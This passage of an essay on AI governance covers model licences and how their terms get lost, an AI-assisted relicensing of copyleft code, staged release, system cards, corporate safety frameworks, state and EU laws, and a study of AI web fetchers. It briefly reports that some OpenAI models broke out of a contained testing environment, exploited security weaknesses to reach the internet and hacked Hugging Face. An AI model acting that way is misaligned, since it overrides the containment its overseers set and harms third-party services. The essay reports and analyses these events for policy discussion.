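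Judges have so far dealt mainly with the opposite question, whether weights infringe other people's copyright. In November 2025 an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of memorised song lyrics. If the Munich court is right, a model's weights may contain copyright material that belongs to songwriters and not to the developer.

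Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it. Suppose Ana accepts a developer's terms, downloads its model and reposts the file elsewhere without the terms. Ben then downloads it from her. The developer can sue Ana for breaking her promise, but it has no contract claim against Ben because he never agreed to the terms. If it owned a copyright in the model, it could sue him for copying without permission.

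### What model licences require

Developers have still written ambitious licences. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let anyone use, change and share a model but list forbidden uses. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, prohibited uses such as giving medical advice and generating disinformation meant to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same bans on recipients. The licence borrows copyleft's method of attaching terms to every later copy, but the terms restrict what people do with the model instead of requiring them to share source code. Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with licences of this kind by the end of 2023, in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024).

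Meta's licence for its Llama models combines bans on certain uses with commercial terms. A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Products that use Llama must display "Built with Llama", and developers who use Llama to make another model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The licence for some later versions withholds rights in the image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union.

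Many programmers resented Meta calling Llama "open source", because a long-standing definition of the term rules out restrictions on who may use a program or for what. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains that definition, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the code used to train and run the model, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, met the definition, but Llama 2 did not.

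The main dispute was over data, because the definition does not require developers to release it. Supporters argued that the law often prevents release, for instance of medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly everyone. Critics, among them Kuhn and Schneier, answered that data is to a model what source code is to a program, and that nobody can rebuild a model from only a description of its data. Meta objected from the other side, saying that no single definition could fit AI. The definition has no legal force, but it affects reputation, because developers who meet it can call their models open source without other people complaining.

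### Licence terms that disappear on the way

Most models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, derive from other models. One developer adapts a model to a new task and uploads the result, and another builds it into an application. The licence terms are supposed to carry over at each step, and several studies have measured how often they do.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that popular hosting sites left out the licence over 70% of the time. When the sites did give a licence, it was wrong in more than half of cases.

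James Jewitt and colleagues followed the chain further in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), which covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms. If every step lost its terms at that rate, 42% of two-step chains and 27% of three-step chains would still carry the original terms. Benjamin Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and also found licences becoming more permissive, often against the terms of the parent model.

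The true rate of violation is probably below 35.5%. A programmer who puts a permissive licence on an application may intend it to cover only the code they wrote, and an application that downloads its model from the original source isn't passing on a copy. But a user who reads the application's licence still won't learn about the restrictions on the model.

Developers often neglect even light licence obligations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt et al., 2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, covering only components labelled with permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and the copyright notice. Of the 6,664 models, 95.8% lacked the licence text, and only 5.75% of applications kept a model's notices in proper form. Most of this is surely carelessness, since including a text file takes almost no effort. Breaking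 such a rule harms few people, and nobody complains.

Developers have done little to enforce such terms. Peter Henderson and Lemley, the legal scholar who doubted online norms in 1998, concluded in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over them, and that the terms might well not hold up in court. The firmest action came in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked and Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them. Hosting sites usually comply with such notices without checking whether the copyright exists, so the notices did not settle whether copyright protects model weights. Copies stayed available elsewhere.

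Other developers have relied on embarrassment. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, suggested on the page hosting the leaked file that the uploader might consider giving credit. That May, a small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V. Users noticed that it behaved almost exactly like a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. It could also read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill the Chinese researchers had taught their model using scans they had made and labelled themselves and had not published. Two of the team apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V within days.

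A commercial arrangement settled a more recent dispute. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, released a model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A user found the Kimi name in the software's network traffic. Moonshot's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. After a day of accusations, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised partner. A Cursor founder conceded that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

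These informal sanctions worked on people who had a reputation to protect and whom other researchers or suppliers were watching. They would not reach the person the RAIL drafters had in mind, an anonymous user who ignores the ban on disinformation. He runs the model on his own computer, where nobody else can see what he does with it.

Only one lawsuit has come close to testing copyleft on a neural network. In 2021, the volunteers who write the chess program Stockfish sued the German company ChessBase over Fat Fritz 2, which they described as Stockfish with a different network and few other changes. ChessBase settled in November 2022, agreeing to appoint a compliance officer and, for a year, to stop selling products that contained Stockfish. The volunteers had copyright in the program's code, so the judges never had to decide whether anyone could own the network.

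Of the six conditions for a norm to survive, law supplied two for code almost completely, affordable sanctions and a fallback, and helped with a third by putting the rule in words that a court can interpret. For weights it supplies little of this:

| Condition | Copyleft code | Weights under a restrictive licence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing dealings | Device makers need the next version of Linux | A user with a copy may need nothing more |
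| Visible violations | Often, from traces in the product | Missing labels are public, private use is not |
| Affordable sanctions | Any substantial author can seek a court order | Public complaint, or a contract claim against whoever agreed |
| Small gain from defecting | Usually, since releasing code is cheap | Varies, and large for a user whose purpose is banned |
| Clear rule | Mostly, with disputes such as Vizio's | Often vague, with terms that differ between models |
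| Fallback | Copyright binds everyone who copies | Copyright uncertain, and a downloaded copy cannot be recalled |

### Rewriting copyleft code with AI

Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. Stallman's project began by imitating Unix, a commercial operating system. The cautious method is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and describes its behaviour, and a second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. In the 1980s companies used this method to make legal substitutes for the built-in software of IBM's personal computers. It was slow and expensive, so obeying the GPL was cheaper for most companies.

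AI models have made it much easier to rewrite a program and release it under a different licence. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, the long-time maintainer of chardet, released version 7 of the program, which detects a text file's character encoding and is downloaded by other software more than 100 million times a month. Earlier versions had a copyleft licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License. Blanchard wrote the new version in days with Anthropic's Claude and released it under the permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, returned to object in a post headed "No right to relicense this project". He argued that the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation, because Blanchard knew the old code thoroughly, and that using a code generator gave Blanchard no extra rights.

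Blanchard agreed that he had not followed the traditional method. He said he had started from an empty folder and told Claude not to draw on copyleft code. He also compared the two versions using JPlag, a program that detects copied code by comparing the structure of programs. The new release was less than 2% similar to the old one, whereas ordinary successive releases had been around 80% or more similar.

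Blanchard probably has the better legal argument. A clean room is a way to prove that nobody copied, and a programmer who knows the old code can still write something that doesn't infringe. But Claude had very likely seen chardet's code in training, and no court has ruled on what that means for a rewrite. Much of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the project's name and its place in other people's software, which meant that programs relying on Pilgrim's work moved to the new licence when they next updated. If he had published the same code under another name, fewer people would have objected, though his legal position would have been much the same.

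Copyleft in general weakens when programs become easier to replace. A company that disliked the GPL used to face years of work to replace a good program, so releasing some source code looked like the better option. Where a rewrite takes days, the company can switch to its own version without infringing anything, which leaves no grounds for a letter from Welte or a suit like the Conservancy's.

The new code may also be hard to protect. The US Copyright Office holds that text an AI system generates from a person's prompts alone has no human author and so no copyright, though whatever the person adds or arranges can have some. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the rule that authors must be human. To the extent that Claude wrote chardet 7, Blanchard may therefore have no copyright with which to enforce even the MIT licence's only condition, that people who copy the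 program keep his notice.

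## Releasing AI models: staged release, test reports and published safety limits

A licence can restrict what people do with a model only after its release, but three other norms apply at or before release. Developers hold back models they consider dangerous, or release them in stages. When they launch a model, they publish a system card, which describes its abilities, tests and risks. They also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A handful of competing companies developed all three norms, and California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of them into law.

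### Holding a model back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The program continued any text a user typed, often convincingly, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It first released a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, then larger ones in May and August. Some researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger for publicity. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any misuse, but it could not have done much after August, when the copy came out.

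Starting in 2020, OpenAI offered its newer models only through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse and close accounts. Most leading American developers now do the same, so holding back a model usually means choosing who gets access.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. By June access had widened from about 50 organisations to 150 in more than 15 countries, according to a personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The blog also says that a group on the chat service Discord got in by guessing the model's web address, with the help of a contractor's access. On 9 June, after about two months of the strictest limits, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

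*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis, though its claims about the model also served as advertising.

OpenAI followed in September. *Path to Astra* rated the company's GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards. According to the blog post, the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses attack work.

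So two rivals adopted much the same practice within five months, although no law required it. Both also had selfish reasons. A company would face lawsuits and angry legislators if its public model broke into hospitals, and it can still earn money by offering a model only to selected customers. Companies therefore gain less from breaking this norm than it seems, at least if they keep their models on their own servers.

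Developers of open-weight models can't choose their users, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, so a careful developer can only test the model before release. In 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss open-weight models for extra tests, in which its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still stayed below the "High" level in OpenAI's framework, so the company published the weights that August. Most open-weight developers, including the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, publish the weights when a model is ready or soon after.

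Open-weight releases limit how much other developers can achieve by holding back. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A company that withholds a dangerous ability therefore gives defenders roughly three months to prepare before an open-weight model has it.

### Models that never launch

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

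The norms of staged release and publishing a system card apply only when a company launches a model. A company that kept its strongest model internal would not be expected to do either, so outsiders would know least about the most capable systems. Unreleased models have already caused harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. They also hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

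An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports that cover training as well as released products. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring of models that staff use. Both companies are extending their own rules to models that have not been released. Anyone can see that a system card is missing, but if staff ignore an internal monitoring rule, the breach may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

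### Late, thin and missing system cards

Since 2023 the leading American developers have usually published a system card with each major model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the companies' promise of public reporting into seven items. A developer should report a model's abilities, its limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, risks to society, and the results of deliberate attacks on the model. Companies have fallen short in several ways:

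| Company | Model and launch | What was missing | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Any card for 22 days, then a six-page one | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Any card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | Any card for six weeks | An adviser said xAI had run tests, but it had not published them |
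| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The risk tiers its own framework called for | It had assessed both models under a different framework |

Google published a fuller card in late April 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it in an open letter of breaking its international commitments. Google's excuse that the model was "experimental" was weak, because the model was open to the public. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI's release of Grok 4, and one called it reckless. xAI published a card on 20 August. Anthropic has published cards the most regularly. Its 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 came out on launch day in May 2025.

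Google and xAI probably gave way eventually because a missing card is easy to see and complaining about one takes a few minutes. A card with little detail is harder to challenge because outsiders can't rerun most of the tests. The rule is also vague, and each company's excuse depended on a word such as "frontier" or "experimental" that it had defined for itself.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model contained almost nothing on safety. The revised version published in the journal *Nature* that September, after peer review, included a safety assessment. The journal could ask for one because DeepSeek wanted to publish there.

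Disclosure in general seems to be declining. Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria and the set of companies changed between the two years, so part of the drop may be due to those changes.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do, but they did not commit to stopping at any particular level of danger. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a new model that only matched competitors' models was not covered. Wang and colleagues note that in September 2023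 the White House began comparing each new model with the company's own best one instead.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set limits above which they would consider a risk intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but some companies were late. xAI, for example, brought a draft, promised a final version by May and published it in August.

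Anthropic wrote the first such framework in September 2023. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But that version also narrowed one safeguard by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. The company explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people getting round a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through clever prompts than through theft. That may well be right, but a limit doesn't constrain a company much if the company adjusts it a week before it takes effect.

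OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new text, if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions: the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version, but still referred readers to this one when it rated Astra in September. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

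Anthropic replaced its old promise on 24 February 2026 because of what it describes as a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do research on the strongest models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Under an appendix, it will be stricter with models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that would double the pace of AI progress.

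| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full safeguards | Its own plan, which may fall short of its advice to the industry |
| What changes it | A rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe, or clear evidence that none will soon have such a model |
| Effect | Safeguards may loosen | Anthropic must delay until it matches the rivals' safety, or can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
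| If the company can't tell what its rivals are doing | Safeguards stay | No duty to delay |

Both clauses are forms of conditional cooperation, as with the two traders who stay honest until one catches the other cheating, but they treat doubt in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has defected before it relaxes. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant rival is behaving well before its duty to wait applies, so one secretive company is enough to lift the duty. If Anthropic had four such rivals and thought each 80% likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, if the cases are independent. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this is a statement of intent that sets no condition anyone could check.

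Retaliation here is also closer to littering because someone else has littered. A developer that drops its safeguards because a rival has dropped its own hurts the rival a little, through stronger competition, and hurts everyone else much more.

Reactions to Anthropic's change were mixed. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee speaking personally pointed out that earlier versions had always allowed for revision if others did not make similar commitments, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to go ahead when it would be dangerous. GovAI, a British research centre, judged in *Anthropic's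 RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

GovAI is right that a promise is worth little if it would break under pressure, but Anthropic made the change before the pressure came. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

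### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each item they found enough evidence for. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 items (83%), and Apple scored lowest with four (13%). The average was 53%.

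The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17% across three items. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The average works out to eight of 48 possible points, all earned by the other five.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership probably earned them some points, because two of the items concern having a forum for sharing information. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same things without them.

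In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed how much companies had promised in the 12 frameworks published after Seoul. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

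SaferAI chose the criteria and the weights, and its standard is demanding because aviation had decades to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But the complaint about vagueness doesn't depend on the scale, because nobody outside a company can say whether its safeguards are "adequate" in the way that Törbel's villagers could count cows. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that received the top score.

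### Why rivals seldom punish each other

Other developers are best able to judge a competitor's safety work, but they have few ways to act on what they know.

A developer can see a rival's published system card but not its tests, training or unreleased models, so q, the chance of catching a breach in the repeated game, is low.

A developer can also gain a lot by defecting. If the extra gain from one breach is 20 points, compared with 2 for the traders, and rivals notice one breach in ten, honesty is the better choice only if d, the weight on the next round, is at least 0.99. That means expecting about a hundred more rounds. Some developers expect far fewer, because they think the first company to automate AI research could pull ahead for good, leaving no later round in which to punish it.

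Even a developer that caught a rival breaking a norm could do little about it. Ranchers could refuse favours to an offending neighbour, and Usenet administrators could refuse messages from an offending site, but AI companies mostly don't depend on each other's goodwill. They have used public criticism instead, as with Grok 4. They might agree on a joint limit and on penalties for crossing it, but competition law makes that risky. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures.

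On 18 September 2026 subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The plaintiffs will struggle if they have only public statements, because American courts require evidence of an agreement, not just of rivals acting alike. But defending a suit takes money and time even for a company that wins, and executives will be more careful about what they say to each other.

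The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would probably cover sharing test results and methods, which competitors in other industries already do. It is less likely to cover an agreement to stop training models.

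OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in the same month. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" that none would cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal and points out as a difficulty that Anthropic's models use many more tokens, the pieces in which models read text, per word than OpenAI's.

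Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with an average error of 1.2 units per word. If one company splits each word into 1.5 tokens on average and the other into 2, their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A limit at 0.7, around where Pachocki expects new abilities to appear, would stop the second company but not the first. Converting the figures to a common unit could fix this, but the companies would have to agree on a method and trust each other's figures. Pachocki mentions other measurements, which could include a converted one.

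Companies have sometimes held back on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its new measures to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In both cases the danger was partly to the company itself, which is an easier reason to stop than a danger to everyone.

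### California makes the promise binding

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill stricter than the later SB 53, and then convened a group of experts to advise him. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, used the group's "trust but verify" approach to expand SB 53, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

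SB 53 turned two of the norms into legal duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must publish a report when they release a new model. The act also went beyond the norms by banning misleading statements about compliance and protecting whistleblowers. It requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and to send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with the full set of duties and much less for the leading ones.

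*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators dropped safety and liability provisions from California's act after the technology industry lobbied against them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the act's whistleblower protections, which now mainly cover employees whose job is to handle safety risks. The act does not let the state stop a release or require companies to set strict limits. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so clauses about rivals remain lawful.

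The first accusation that a company had broken California's new AI safety law came within six weeks. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by models with that rating. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its own wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitute measures. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, found the episode embarrassing because the law asks for so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's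 office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers its duties under SB 53 and the European code. The older Preparedness Framework still describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Under the new framework, OpenAI assigns each model a tier from one to three for each of four risks. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned these tiers to any major model since, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such an omission would matter most for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a system, because the older framework has no assessment for it.

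Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in documents separate from its scaling policy. This is a sensible precaution for a company that expects close scrutiny from regulators, but it leaves the more ambitious promises out of the text that prosecutors are most likely to enforce.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, probably because the incidents that companies must report mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic danger. Wiener calls the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that already pays for precautions has an interest in seeing its competitors pay for them too.

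### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. The New York act still added shorter deadlines, with 72 hours to report an incident, along with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three.

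The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice kept more of what companies had promised in Seoul. It covers only the most powerful models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's four categories come from this list. Signatories choose their own thresholds but promise not to go ahead with a model unless its risks are acceptable under those thresholds. They also bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

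The code, however, keeps little of the practice of publishing these documents. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office can demand more information than any journalist could, but a group like the Midas Project would have little or nothing to check a company's conduct against.

| | California | New York | EU safety chapter |
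|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which risks to cover | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | The code, for four risks |
| Who reads the framework | Anyone | Anyone | The AI Office, with a public summary at most |
| Must a company hold back a dangerous model? | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, by thresholds it sets itself |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
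| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer (2026), described three proposals that were pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would make the judgements about staged release that developers make now.

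The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with access to unreleased models, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, so companies would not have to agree on a limit among themselves. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

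### Proven practice or self-written rules

On a favourable reading of these laws, legislators waited until the industry had worked out a practice and then made it compulsory. GovAI traces the California, New York and European rules to frameworks that companies had already written. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that regulators who act too soon may entrench bad rules. They see the act's main product as evidence that later laws can use. The act has already produced some through the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which would have been only another complaint about a system card without the duty to follow a published framework.

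The unfavourable reading is that the companies wrote the rules they would have to obey and their lobbyists removed what they disliked. Lemley's warning about norms that ignore harm to outsiders applies here, and so does the example of Responsible Care. People also move between the two sides. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* joined OpenAI and another joined Anthropic, both after finishing their work on it. A third now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports.

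The record fits the second reading better on limits. Legislators copied the well-established practice of publishing a framework, but companies had never shown that they would keep to a limit. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew the best-known limit in the industry, and the act did not prevent this. The EU chapter comes closer to requiring limits, but the companies still set them. The record fits the favourable reading better on detection. The Hugging Face hack became public because OpenAI disclosed it, and the amendments OpenAI requested in August could make such disclosures compulsory.

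## AI agents on other people's websites

The norms on releasing models concern a small number of developers, who can at least read each other's system cards. When people use a model as an agent on the web, its conduct also affects the owners of millions of websites, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. It isn't obvious whether an agent should follow the rules for crawlers, the rules for people or new ones. Developers disagree, and the first American appeals court to consider a version of the question gave an answer that covers only some agents.

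### Part browser, part crawler

Most of the web's rules assume one of three kinds of visitor: a browser, which fetches a page to show it to one person; a crawler, which collects pages in bulk; or a shared cache, which keeps a copy of a page and serves it to many people. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) uses these three kinds to describe AI search.

An AI assistant that searches the web works partly like a browser. If Ana asks whether a restaurant opens on Mondays, a user-triggered fetcher downloads the restaurant's page, as her browser would. Software then reduces the page to text for a model to read, so Ana gets an answer without seeing the photographs or advertisements. If Ben asks about the same restaurant ten minutes later, the service may answer from the copy it fetched for Ana, in which case the restaurant's server records only one visit.

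On Cloudflare's network, fetches of this kind grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Other agents go further and click buttons, fill in forms or buy things in a person's name. Website owners, engineers and some developers are trying to hold all of them to four norms:

- Name yourself honestly. Each request to a website carries a User-Agent header, a line of text in which a program gives its name.
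- Follow the site's instructions, above all robots.txt.
- Don't overload the site. A server in difficulty can send a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait before trying again.
- Respect the terms of service, the contract that a site offers its visitors.

The first three come from the etiquette of crawlers, and nothing in the web's basic machinery enforces them.

### What the fetchers did

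Chen and colleagues, most of them at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, tested these habits between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They put up two websites and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI questions about pages on them. Each page had its own address, so the researchers could match a request in the server's log to the question that caused it. Each page also contained codes that nobody could guess, so they could tell from the answer whether the service had read the page.

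| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the header | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
| Read robots.txt first? | No | Yes, for 99.9% of page requests | No request traced to it |
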